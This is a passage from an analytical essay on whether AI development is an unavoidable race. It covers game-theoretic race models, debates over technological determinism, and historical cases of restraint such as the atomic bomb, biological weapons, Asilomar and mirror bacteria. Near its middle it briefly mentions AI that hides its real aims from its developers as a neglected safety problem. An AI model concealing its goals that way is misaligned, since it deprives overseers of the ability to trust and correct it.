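If *π* is 80%, *V* is 10, *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, a country's expected payoff is −13 if it deploys first and −20 if it lets its rival do so. Each country would therefore deploy an AGI that it expects to leave it worse off. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". With these values of *π*, *D* and *I*, it covers any *V* between 1.25 and 26.25. If *D* doubles, the upper end rises to 51.25.

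The result depends on what a country expects if it waits. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys at the same moment the country would have, and with the same risk, so waiting neither prevents a catastrophe nor gives anyone time to make the AGI safer. The comparison leaves out the payoff when both hold back, which is 0. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive and a more destructive war does discourage a first strike.

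The size of the catastrophe matters again if waiting might prevent it. Suppose the rival might also hold back, in which case both countries get 0. In the example, deploying first is then the better choice only if the rival is more than 65% likely to deploy. If *D* doubles to 200, that threshold rises to 82.5%.

Tan defends his assumption on the grounds that he is modelling a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. This could describe the end of a race, when a rival has a finished system and may release it at any moment. The assumption is less convincing years earlier, when neither side can deploy anything and both can still change course. Tan accepts something similar when he discusses monitoring. A country with proof that its rival is far from AGI could put safety first, but it might sprint to finish if it learned that the rival was almost done.

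Even under less extreme assumptions, fear of being overtaken can still make racing the only equilibrium. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a joint pause avoids catastrophe, but two nearly level states both race if they fear a rival's lead more than they fear losing control. The states choose only once, so neither can offer to keep pausing for as long as the other does. Greater uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, because neither state can be confident that it would win by racing.

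A developer that thinks it is safer than its rivals has a further reason to go first. In Tan's example, a country puts its own chance of deploying safely at 80% and its rival's at 70%, so deploying first avoids an expected loss of 10. The country would then deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing to it, just to stop the rival. In this case, a larger potential catastrophe makes the race worse. Tan therefore expects that a limited AI disaster could speed up the race by frightening developers who trust only themselves.

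Tan proposes changing the payoffs through liability for unsafe deployment or a treaty that shares the prize. In his example, the first country would wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two countries together only if the second got about 49% of the prize. With an equal split, neither would gain by going first. But a promise to share afterwards is itself an agreement between rivals, and the loser would have to trust a winner that, on Tan's assumptions, it could no longer resist.

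## Whether someone else would build it anyway

A race can explain why none of today's AI developers stops. Inevitability is the stronger claim that somebody would build advanced AI even if these developers had never started or all gave up. Game theory can't settle this, since every game begins with a fixed list of players. People who believe AI is inevitable argue mostly from the history of invention.

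### The evidence from history

Barnett and colleagues describe technology as a tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. They think people discover this tree rather than design it, and their main evidence is that inventors working separately often make the same invention at about the same time.

In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process smelters still use to make aluminium, which dissolves its oxide in molten cryolite and passes a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for telephones of almost the same design. Bell's papers were fifth in that day's register and Gray's were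 thirty-ninth.

Societies that had no contact with each other have also developed similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztec and Spanish civilisations had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Yet both irrigated their fields, laid out streets in grids around squares, used money and understood zero. Both also had a monarch, a hereditary nobility and a professional army.

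Barnett and colleagues think AI follows the same pattern. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

They accept that societies have given up some technologies, but argue that this is easy only when a substitute works about as well and costs little more. People can do without nuclear power because they can burn coal or gas, but nothing else does what nuclear weapons do. They argue that AI has no substitute, because a machine could in principle do any task, and that a country that refused it would soon fall far behind.

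### Eventually, soon or in the same form

"Someone else would have built it" can mean that someone would have done so eventually, at about the same time, or in the same form. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to build something dangerous. If the next builder would finish twenty years later, or would build a safer version, the decision still has large consequences.

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, but that nobody can know it in advance. So they accepted a version of the fifth step of the argument from incentives (that development continues whatever individuals prefer) but rejected the sixth (that its results can be forecast).

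Kelly (2010) describes a search of biographies, letters and notebooks for cases of multiple discovery between 1420 and 1901. Five men had claims to the steamboat, and at least six said they had independently applied electricity to railways. The sociologist Robert K. Merton later went further, arguing in a passage quoted by Barnett and colleagues that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

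A list of twins (inventions that people made independently of each other) can show that there are many, but not what share of inventions has one. Ogburn and Thomas searched for twins and listed 148 from almost five centuries, or about one every three years. To calculate the share, they would also have needed to count the inventions without a twin. That count might include inventions that would have had a twin if a second inventor hadn't abandoned the work on hearing that someone else had finished. Broad categories can cause the opposite error by counting different inventions as twins. Five steamboats, for example, are one invention only if the differences between them don't matter.

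The time between independent discoveries of the same thing varies. Kelly gives three examples from chemistry, including the liquefaction of oxygen, in which the discoveries came within about a month of each other. But *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* notes that a scientist sometimes rediscovers what somebody else found years earlier. It suggests that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. The number of investigators is partly a matter of choice, since governments and companies decide what to fund.

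Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at the theory of natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus. *Progression of the Inevitable* argues that if Darwin had died on the Beagle voyage, Wallace would have all the credit today. Darwin is a good example of a replaceable discoverer. He also held back while he had no rival, and published only when Wallace's discovery provoked him.

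Twin inventions show that individual inventors are replaceable. Without Hall, the world would still have had Héroult's process in 1886. But Barnett and colleagues' claim also has to hold for choices people make together, and twin inventions don't show what would have happened if everyone able to invent the process had decided against it.

The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish supports the claim that someone else would eventually build a technology, but it is little help in predicting when. The two societies had much in common in 1519, but only the Spanish could send an army across the Atlantic. Two societies could make the same developments centuries apart and still count as converging. The details also varied. Barnett and colleagues themselves note that scribes wrote on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt, bamboo in China and bark paper in Mesoamerica.

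The GPT-4 example is some evidence about timing, and two years is a short gap. But it is a single case, and it shows how quickly OpenAI used the computing power, not how quickly anyone else would have. Other companies matched GPT-4 later, when they already knew such a model was possible. Nobody can observe how long they would have taken without knowing that.

The evidence is weakest on what form AI would take if someone else built it. Hall and Héroult probably found the same process independently because chemistry offers few good ways to make cheap aluminium. Whether AI replaces workers or assists them depends partly on what customers buy and what laws allow, so cases like Hall and Héroult's are a poor guide to it.

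### Unused wheels and subsidised power

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* replies to Barnett and colleagues point by point. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. Drago thinks their essay's determinism is closer to faith than to science and conveniently excuses the people who hold it. He has a commercial interest too, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that serves individual users.

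Drago's main historical example is the wheel. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport, even though the Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals. Drago answers that people can push carts themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. He also mentions the geared astronomical computer that Greeks built in the second century BC, which nobody equalled until at least the fourteenth century AD.

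A determinist could answer that the Aztecs' neighbours had no carts either, so the Aztecs lost no wars or markets by going without. This is reasonable, but it changes the theory by requiring pressure from rivals as well as the prerequisites for an invention. A society whose rivals don't put it at a disadvantage for lacking a useful technology may ignore that technology for centuries. Mexico City is full of cars today, but Drago points out that the spread of a technology is different from its independent invention.

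Drago's modern example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised wind and solar power when fossil fuels were cheaper, and costs fell as production grew, until renewables could compete. Barnett and colleagues can reply that they already allow people some choice in fields with substitutes, such as energy. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, offers a more general reply in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He thinks people often overstate path dependence, the tendency of early investments to lock in one technology, and that the technology that won would usually have won anyway because of its costs and benefits.

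If Dafoe is right, subsidies may have made solar power cheap sooner without changing which energy source eventually dominates. The timing still matters, because people burn more coal until solar becomes cheap.

Dafoe also doubts that many people can steer technology in the way Drago proposes. They would have to identify two workable routes before the market does, then predict which will have the better consequences. Anyone who could reliably identify such routes early could make a fortune. Still, Dafoe thinks the attempt is sometimes worthwhile. His example is the seat belt, which someone could have invented in time for the first cars.

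Drago hopes that AI that assists people can follow solar power's path. He expects it to have more customers than AI that replaces workers, and therefore to improve faster and become cheaper. The opportunity may not last, because people who lose their jobs can no longer buy much. Barnett and colleagues' best answer is that a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once, while a cleaner with better tools can clean only one at a time. A large cost advantage from working at that scale could easily outweigh faster improvement. Drago admits that he cannot guarantee success, and neither side has measured how large its claimed advantage would be.

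He also charges that nothing could prove the thesis wrong. Determinists can count any technology people develop as confirmation. If people give one up, determinists can say it didn't offer a decisive advantage, and if people haven't developed one yet, determinists can say they will later. Determinists could avoid this problem by naming in advance the technologies that offer a decisive advantage and setting a deadline for each. Barnett and colleagues do the first for AI by saying plainly that full automation will come, but they set no deadline, so no delay, however long, would prove them wrong.

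### How long the opportunity stays open

Drago's last example is AI itself. He argues that several unforced choices brought it forward by decades. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, although secrecy would have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and donors who expected no return promised it a billion dollars. His evidence for "decades" is that experts now expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2020. But a change in forecasts can't show when AI would have arrived without those choices.

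Dafoe gives the best reason to think the difference was smaller. Researchers understood how to train neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make the method useful. Once they were, any doctoral student could experiment, so somebody was likely to make the breakthrough soon. On this view, a breakthrough can't come before the computing power exists and is unlikely to come long after.

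But an expensive system may remain unaffordable to most researchers for many years. Suppose that an experiment costs $10 million when a large company can first afford it, and that the cost halves every two years. It would take twenty years to fall to about $10,000, which a doctoral student might be able to find. If it halved every year, it would still take ten. In the meantime, only organisations with a lot of money could run the experiment, and they could choose not to. Dafoe's argument is therefore much stronger for a clever idea that anyone can test on a small computer than for a model that needs a large data centre.

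### How competition selects technologies

In earlier academic work, including a 2015 paper, Dafoe asked why historians disagree so much about determinism. Historians who study how particular people designed a bicycle or an aeroplane find arguments, accidents and dead ends, while those who study change over centuries find steady trends, such as faster transport and greater energy use. Dafoe thinks both groups may be right about what they study. He compares the second group to someone who notices that the tides follow the Moon but can't explain how.

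He attributes this to competition. A group can ignore a new technology, but if another group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, the first must eventually adopt it too or lose its resources to the other. He says technology opens a door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through." People in every society may choose freely, but over time the choices that survive are those that helped a society compete.

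Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. By his account, they gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until nobody knew how to make them. This lasted about two centuries. In 1853, the American Commodore Perry arrived with steamships, showed what his cannon could do to the shore, and said he would return with more ships. After some fifteen years of upheaval, Japan began to learn everything it could about Western industry.

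The sea had protected Japan from its rivals for most of that time. Selection is weak when rivals are far away or at peace, and when a technology takes a long time to bring benefits. Barnett and colleagues use this delay to explain why nobody has developed human cloning. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined in modern times, though he thinks fear of falling behind an adversary still motivates governments.

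None of these conditions seems to protect anyone from competition in AI. Developers are close rivals, and a better model can attract customers within weeks. But Dafoe's mechanism better explains why the second society adopts a technology than why the first one does. Perry could threaten Japan because the United States already had steamships. If only a few organisations can afford to take the next step in AI and all of them decline, nobody has the advantage that would force the others to follow.

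Competition also works through expectations, because societies can adapt before they suffer a defeat. A government can imagine losing a war to a better-armed rival and buy the weapons first, much as an aircraft designer can test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a crash. But societies can misjudge what competition requires, and a government that overestimates its rival's progress may start a programme that the real threat did not justify.

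A further objection to determinism is that humanity may get better at making decisions together. Past inventors worked in a world with few international institutions, so their record may be weak evidence of what a better-organised world could refuse. Determinists can reply that such institutions take generations to build, while AI may need only years or decades. But Barnett and colleagues concede that bans and regulations can delay a technology. Delay gives governments more time to learn to cooperate, so a society that can delay AI may later be able to shape or refuse it.

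### "If I don't, someone else will"

Individuals also use this argument when deciding whether to take a job or publish a discovery. Someone else often will do the work, but they may do it later or do only part of it.

Dafoe's example from AI safety is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Researchers who were worried about AGI developed the method, and it became essential to commercial chatbots. Dafoe suggests that without these researchers it might have arrived two years later, when companies needed it for their products. This is a guess, but it illustrates how people can affect when a technology arrives even if someone else would almost certainly have developed it.

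Suppose a researcher is about to discover a method she considers harmful. Everyone else working on the problem has a combined hazard rate of 0.5 a year, so they would take two years on average to find it. The table shows the chance that someone else has found the method if she drops it.

| Years after she drops it | Chance that someone else has found it |
|---|---|
| **1** | 39% |
| **2** | 63% |
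| **5** | 92% |
| **10** | 99% |

She would be right that someone else will almost certainly find it, but her decision would still delay the discovery by two years on average. If the harm depends on how well people have prepared, the delay could be valuable.

Rivals may also replace only part of what a firm does. Suppose that each of five developers has a hazard rate of 0.1 a year for reaching some dangerous capability, so the first gets there after two years on average. If one developer closes, the average rises to two and a half years. But its staff and customers may go to its rivals. If this replaces half of the lost effort, the average is about 2.2 years, so the closure delays the capability by less than three months. There is no delay if the rivals gain as much as the closed firm gave up, and the capability arrives sooner if the staff work better in their new jobs.

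That calculation assumes the remaining developers don't change their plans in response. They might slow down, as they do in Gan's model when one developer almost stops its capability research, or they might see a chance to win and speed up.

One employee usually matters less than a firm. If an engineer resigns, the post stays empty for three months, and the successor is 90% as productive, the employer loses about a third of the engineer's work in the first year. A few people are much harder to replace. Drago reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, after a refusal, reportedly added another five hundred million. Meta may have offered part of that money to keep the researcher away from a rival, but it evidently didn't think just anyone could do the job.

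Drago also finds it odd that Mechanize recruits people to bring about something it calls inevitable. He compares it to Karl Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet to start one. But people can want an inevitable event to happen sooner, as Barnett and colleagues do. This answer assumes that the people they hire will change the timing, so an engineer who joins for that reason can't also claim that joining makes no difference.

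Drago argues that people remain responsible for what they do even when their incentives are strong. A shopkeeper who knowingly sells poison to a murderer isn't innocent just because the shop next door would have sold it. Someone who accepts this can still care whether others would build the technology anyway, since that affects how much good a refusal does. But a developer who predicts that others will go ahead is predicting the behavior of people who may be reasoning in the same way. If the situation is a stag hunt, each developer may continue only because it expects the others to, even though all of them could have stopped together.

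The same reasoning applies to beneficial work. If companies would have invented RLHF within two years to improve their products, the researchers who invented it early gained at most those two years for safety. Dafoe therefore suggests looking for safety problems that the market won't solve in time. One candidate is AI that hides its real aims from its developers, because that problem might not appear until systems are already dangerous.

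## Earlier technologies that rivals raced for or gave up

A list of simultaneous inventions leaves out the technologies that people could have developed but didn't. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has found about 160 possible cases, though he says many need much more analysis. His Verfassungsblog essay *Paths Untaken* (2022) mentions the "death dust" radiological weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and Edward Teller's unbuilt design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

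Barnett and colleagues, in turn, list restraints that failed. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

Anyone can add to either list, so its length proves little. It is more useful to take a few cases and ask what someone reasoning from incentives would have predicted in each.

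### The atomic bomb

The German army's ordnance office knew before the invasion of Poland that nuclear fission had military potential. *Eine Waffenschmiede* (Walker 2005), a history of wartime research at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics, says that the office took over the institute as soon as war broke out. In December 1939 Werner Heisenberg reported that nearly pure uranium-235 would make an explosive several orders of magnitude stronger than any other. In July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker added that a reactor would produce a second such explosive, now called plutonium. Both sides in the war knew that a bomb might be possible, so the argument from incentives predicts a race.

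Only one side in the Second World War raced to build nuclear weapons. Until late 1941 most Germans thought the war was nearly won, and their army did not need a wonder weapon. Then the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled. Two days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the army's ordnance office called in the directors of the research institutes and asked for the first time when nuclear weapons would be ready and whether they could affect the war's outcome. Early in 1942 the office concluded that neither side would win the war with nuclear weapons, and it handed the project to a civilian body.

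The Germans also had reason to fear a rival. In September 1941 Weizsäcker sent the armed forces information from a Swedish newspaper about an Allied bomb project, and told the education ministry that the Americans were ahead in nuclear physics. The ordnance office still scaled down the nuclear work, because a bomb, however powerful, would be useless to an army short of men and materials if it came too late.

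The Americans knew much the same physics as the Germans but drew the opposite conclusion, and in 1942 they began to move from research to production while Germany decided not to. In April 1941 Rudolf Ladenburg, an émigré physicist, had passed on a message from Berlin that many German physicists were working on a uranium bomb under Heisenberg, and that the Americans should hurry. The message also claimed that Heisenberg was delaying the work as much as he could. Walker finds that he didn't delay it, though he also didn't push for weapons as hard as he might have. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, warned that German bombs might fall in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no intelligence to support this, and wrongly assumed that because the Germans knew roughly what the Americans knew, they would act on it in the same way.

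By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German bomb project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't treat this conclusion as final while some evidence might still contradict it. In February the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told a few members of Congress that the country was probably in a race, but in June he described the race in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientific side of an intelligence mission in Europe, concluded from captured papers and laboratories that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

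None of this stopped the project. Arjun Makhijani, who interviewed some of its scientists, writes that officials had discussed and apparently rejected Germany as a first target as early as May 1943. In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had joined to deter Hitler, so he asked to leave once he learned that the Germans had given up, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He later asked why others had stayed, and the most common answer was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some scientists thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of them had no moral qualms about the work.

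The case therefore gives the argument from incentives only qualified support. A mistaken belief about a rival was enough to start a race, and by the time better information arrived, the project had acquired other purposes. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm that sees its rival stop will want to stop too. Groves had fairly good evidence that his rival had stopped, but he was fighting a war in which the bomb had other uses, and he had no reason to think that finishing it would harm his own side.

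### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, he said that nobody had reviewed the policy for more than fifteen years and that its objectives had become unclear.

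President Nixon gave up the US stockpile of biological weapons without waiting for a Soviet promise, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that unilateral restraint puts a country at too great a disadvantage. Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, describe these weapons as a less familiar but equally dangerous part of the competition between the superpowers. American doctrine treated the stockpile as a deterrent against biological attack. According to an official State Department history, Nixon hoped to clear the way for the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and for a new convention banning the weapons altogether, which governments began signing in 1972.

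The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the convention gave nobody the right to inspect the plant. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who emigrated to the United States, later said that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's promise to end the American programme and assumed it continued in secret. If so, the Soviet side was in something like a stag hunt, where each side cooperates only if it trusts the other to do the same, and an American promise that nobody could check did not change its behaviour.

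The rivals failed to bind each other, which fits one step of the argument. But the side that held back could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, so it lost very little, which contradicts another step.

It isn't clear whether the United States gave up something it wanted when it renounced biological weapons. The National Security Council's six-month review had concluded that they offered no compelling military advantage. But *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that secret American field trials had shown they could kill on a huge scale. It suggests that American planners feared poorer countries would adopt them as a "poor man's atomic bomb", and that the renunciation was partly a misleading signal that such weapons were hardly worth having. On this account, the United States cared more about limiting their spread than about keeping its own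 stock. Heavy criticism of the government for spraying herbicides in Vietnam probably contributed too. Historians haven't settled how much each motive counted.

### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They worried that a laboratory might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. The request had no legal force. In February 1975 about 140 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work should resume under safety precautions matched to the risk of each experiment, and that scientists should not do the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much American research, issued binding rules for its grant holders in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years.

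Rivalry among scientists is fierce, and a laboratory that ignored the request to pause could have gained a lead of several months. As far as anyone knows, none ignored it, and the incentives help to explain why. A scientist gains little from a discovery without publishing it, and publication would have revealed the breach. The laboratories also depended on public money and on the good opinion of the people who had signed the request. They gave up very little, because the pause covered only some experiments and lasted seven months.

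Grace includes Asilomar in a list of valuable technologies that people have slowed out of caution. Researchers slowed this work but did not give it up. Herbert Boyer, a biochemist who had helped develop the technique, and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and two years later its scientists and their partners produced human insulin in bacteria. Someone could have correctly predicted in 1974 that the work would continue, but people could still influence the conditions under which it did. It is much harder to say whether the rules prevented any harm. The feared microbes never appeared, but the same would have happened if the danger had been slight from the start.

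### Cloned and gene-edited children

Scottish researchers cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018. Many countries forbid human cloning, though no worldwide treaty does, and nobody has convincingly shown that they have cloned a person. Similarly, Grace observes that genetically modifying humans might make a country more competitive, yet countries have barely pursued it, even without explicit coordination.

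Barnett and colleagues' explanation is that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Discounting strongly supports this, since a benefit worth 100 that arrives in thirty years is worth about 23 today at a discount rate of 5% a year, and about 6 at 10%. Few governments would risk a scandal for so small a benefit, and a minister who approved the project would have left office before the cloned children grew up.

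Embryo editing is a better test, because fertility clinics could hope to profit from it much sooner. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. By the end of 2025 no other scientist had announced the birth of an edited child. The argument from incentives implies that he would have had imitators, since he had broken the taboo and the method was no secret.

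The prohibition failed to stop He because he worked in secret, but it made him a warning to others instead of a pioneer. It was also easier to sustain because most couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Testing may not always satisfy everyone. In 2025 American start-ups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, said they would work on editing embryos, and in May that year three cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. Investors now seem to expect a market, which makes this restraint less secure than it was in 2018.

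### Supersonic airliners

President John F. Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner in June 1963, a day after Pan American took options on Concorde, which Britain and France were building together. The Soviet Union was developing a third, the Tupolev Tu-144. This looked like a typical race, with governments paying most of the cost because they feared losing an industry. In March 1971, after a campaign over noise, damage to the atmosphere and expense, Congress withdrew funding for the American airliner, although prototypes of Concorde and the Tu-144 had already flown.

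Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner, and the United States hardly suffered for it. The argument from incentives predicts that Congress would not have dared to stop, or that the country would have suffered if it did. Only fourteen Concordes entered airline service, and the Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. Boeing went on selling slower, larger jets to most of the world's airlines.

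The others continued partly for prestige and partly because Britain and France had signed a treaty in 1962 with no provision for leaving. The British government found in 1964 that it couldn't easily get out. The partners had bound each other to continue a project that one of them already doubted, which is the reverse of the difficulty the argument describes.

American decisions helped to make Concorde a commercial failure, so that failure does not by itself show that Congress was right. In 1973 the American government banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, which closed many of Concorde's best routes. Fuel prices also rose sharply that year.

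### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and might spread with few natural enemies. Some of them had previously been working towards making one, which they thought was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to build one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for the attempt.

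Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where research should stop. They broadly agreed that a living mirror cell was worrying but disagreed about earlier steps, such as building a mirror ribosome, which would let a laboratory make large mirror proteins. Those proteins could be useful, for instance as drugs that the body breaks down slowly. Chemists can already make smaller mirror molecules without any bacterium.

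The argument from incentives supports only a weak prediction here, because nobody expects to earn much from the mirror bacterium itself soon, and its maker would be as exposed to it as everyone else. The case resembles Grace's example of eating sand, where good information is almost enough to stop people. The restraint so far is encouraging, but it has been easy. It will be harder to maintain if other research makes a mirror cell cheap to build, because every capable laboratory would then have to heed the warning, including any that wanted a weapon.

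### The cases compared

The table compares the six cases with AI. Its entries are rough judgements of the situation when people had to decide, and "payoff" means the payoff to whoever would have built the technology.

| | Size of payoff | Speed of payoff | Ease of verification | Capable actors | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atomic bomb, 1942** | Very large | Several years, too slow for Germany | Very hard in wartime | A few states | None |
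| **Biological weapons, 1969** | Small for a nuclear power, large for others | Fairly fast | Very hard | Several states | Nuclear weapons, for those that had them |
| **Recombinant DNA, 1974** | Large | A few years | Fairly easy, because scientists publish | Dozens of laboratories | Few |
| **Cloning and heritable editing** | Small or uncertain | Decades for states, sooner for clinics | Hard before a birth | Many laboratories and clinics | Embryo testing |
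| **Supersonic airliners, 1971** | Doubtful | Several years | Very easy | Three programmes | Ordinary jets |
| **Mirror bacteria, 2024** | Small | A decade or more | Hard | None yet | Mirror molecules made by chemists |
| **AI, 2026** | Very large | Months for new products | Possible for large data centres, hard for what they do | A few leading developers, with others close behind | None for the full range of uses |

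Ease of verification only partly explains when rivals held back. The biologists of 1974 could detect a breach fairly easily, and they kept their promise. But Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner even though it could see that Concorde was flying, and Nixon renounced biological weapons even though the Soviet Union could easily hide its own. Verification matters most when a side will hold back only if its rival does, and in the latter two cases the United States was willing to stop alone.

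The speed and size of the expected payoff explain more. Where builders expected a large gain within a few years, as with recombinant DNA, restraint was short or partial. Restraint has so far lasted where the gain was small, distant or available in some other way. This pattern is worth taking seriously, but it comes from only six cases, chosen because they are well known, so it can't be treated as a general rule.

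### Did anyone want the things they gave up?

A sceptic can object that this pattern shows people give up only what they never much wanted, so the record is not reassuring about AI. Mirror bacteria fit the objection well, and people judged their benefits small before anyone had built one. The airliner fits fairly well, although its economics were still disputed in 1971 and looked clearly bad only later. Cloning fits as far as states are concerned. Heritable editing fits less well now that investors are paying for research on it.

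The other cases do not fit. German officials thought a nuclear bomb would be immensely powerful and doubted only that anyone could have one in time. Biologists wanted recombinant DNA badly enough to resume work within months. Biological weapons fit if judged by the American review's verdict, but the Soviet Union plainly wanted them, and the Americans might have wanted them too if they had not had nuclear weapons.

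Research by AI Impacts supplies better counterexamples. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* defines a resisted temptation as a case where worries about harm to others, or about ethics, outweighed a strong incentive. Its researchers have investigated three, and list many more that they haven't examined. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises the three:

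- Cooling the planet by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the experiments.
- Many countries have blocked or discouraged nuclear power, in some cases at a cost of tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.
- Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought covid vaccines more than a month earlier. Medical ethics boards seldom allow such trials, and nobody ran one for covid until several vaccines had already been approved by the usual route.

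These technologies were valuable to society on any reasonable estimate, but Korzekwa points out that it isn't clear who could have collected the value. A company that cooled the planet would have no way to charge for it, and a vaccine maker that finished a month early might have sold few extra doses. He considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. He notes that AI is different because developers already expect to collect much of what it earns.

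The objection is also flawed because restraint can lower a technology's apparent value. Until about 1970, nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them. Then regulation and public opposition raised the cost of each plant directly and also reduced the number built, so builders learned less. Korzekwa says safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Someone who looked only at today's prices might conclude that nobody gave up anything worth having. Critics of atmospheric cooling likewise say nobody has shown it to be safe, but opposition to experiments is part of the reason.

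For this reason, a fair test has to use what people believed before they held back. Maas warns in his Verfassungsblog essay that observers tend to assume an abandoned technology was never viable. He also thinks they undercount such cases, because histories give rejected proposals much less attention than weapons that were built. Enthusiasts for restraint can make the opposite mistake and treat a technical failure as a choice. Maas includes early electric cars among his cases and attributes their decline to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine, but the weak batteries of the time explain it at least as well.

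Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the true test, since nothing else does the same job. Several states built and kept them, but by Maas's count states considered or began between 31 and 38 programmes and abandoned most of them. Many of those states had the protection of an ally's nuclear weapons, which is a kind of substitute. A narrower but still important form of the objection stands, because none of these cases shows several capable rivals permanently giving up a technology that each expected to bring it a large and quick gain of its own.

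### What AI has in common with them

AI today resembles the bomb in the size of the prize and in how much each side has to guess about the other's progress, but AI earns money as it develops. Maas found that people had given up technologies more readily when they faced a long path with an uncertain reward and nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. He judged in 2022 that these features were absent or weaker for AI. AI research once had the first of these features. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American defence research agency, cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

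Recombinant DNA is the closest match to AI among the cases of restraint. Its benefits were large and fairly near, and the warning came from people doing the work. The precedent suggests that AI developers could postpone particular experiments and resume them later under rules. It gives less reason to think they would, because they compete for customers and can profit from work they keep secret, whereas Berg's colleagues had to publish.

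AI shares the problem of dual use with biological weapons. Inspectors can't always tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant, and Korzekwa points out that a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine. A nuclear power station is much easier to recognise during construction. AI also resembles mirror bacteria in that a disaster could harm the people who built it, but biologists raised the alarm about mirror bacteria before anyone had a business to protect. Korzekwa thinks a taboo works best at that early stage. Much can also depend on one person. Research on cooling the planet was taboo until the respected chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it in 2006, and the number of papers on the subject then rose more than twentyfold in two years. AI, by contrast, has long had a large body of research and many people with careers in it.

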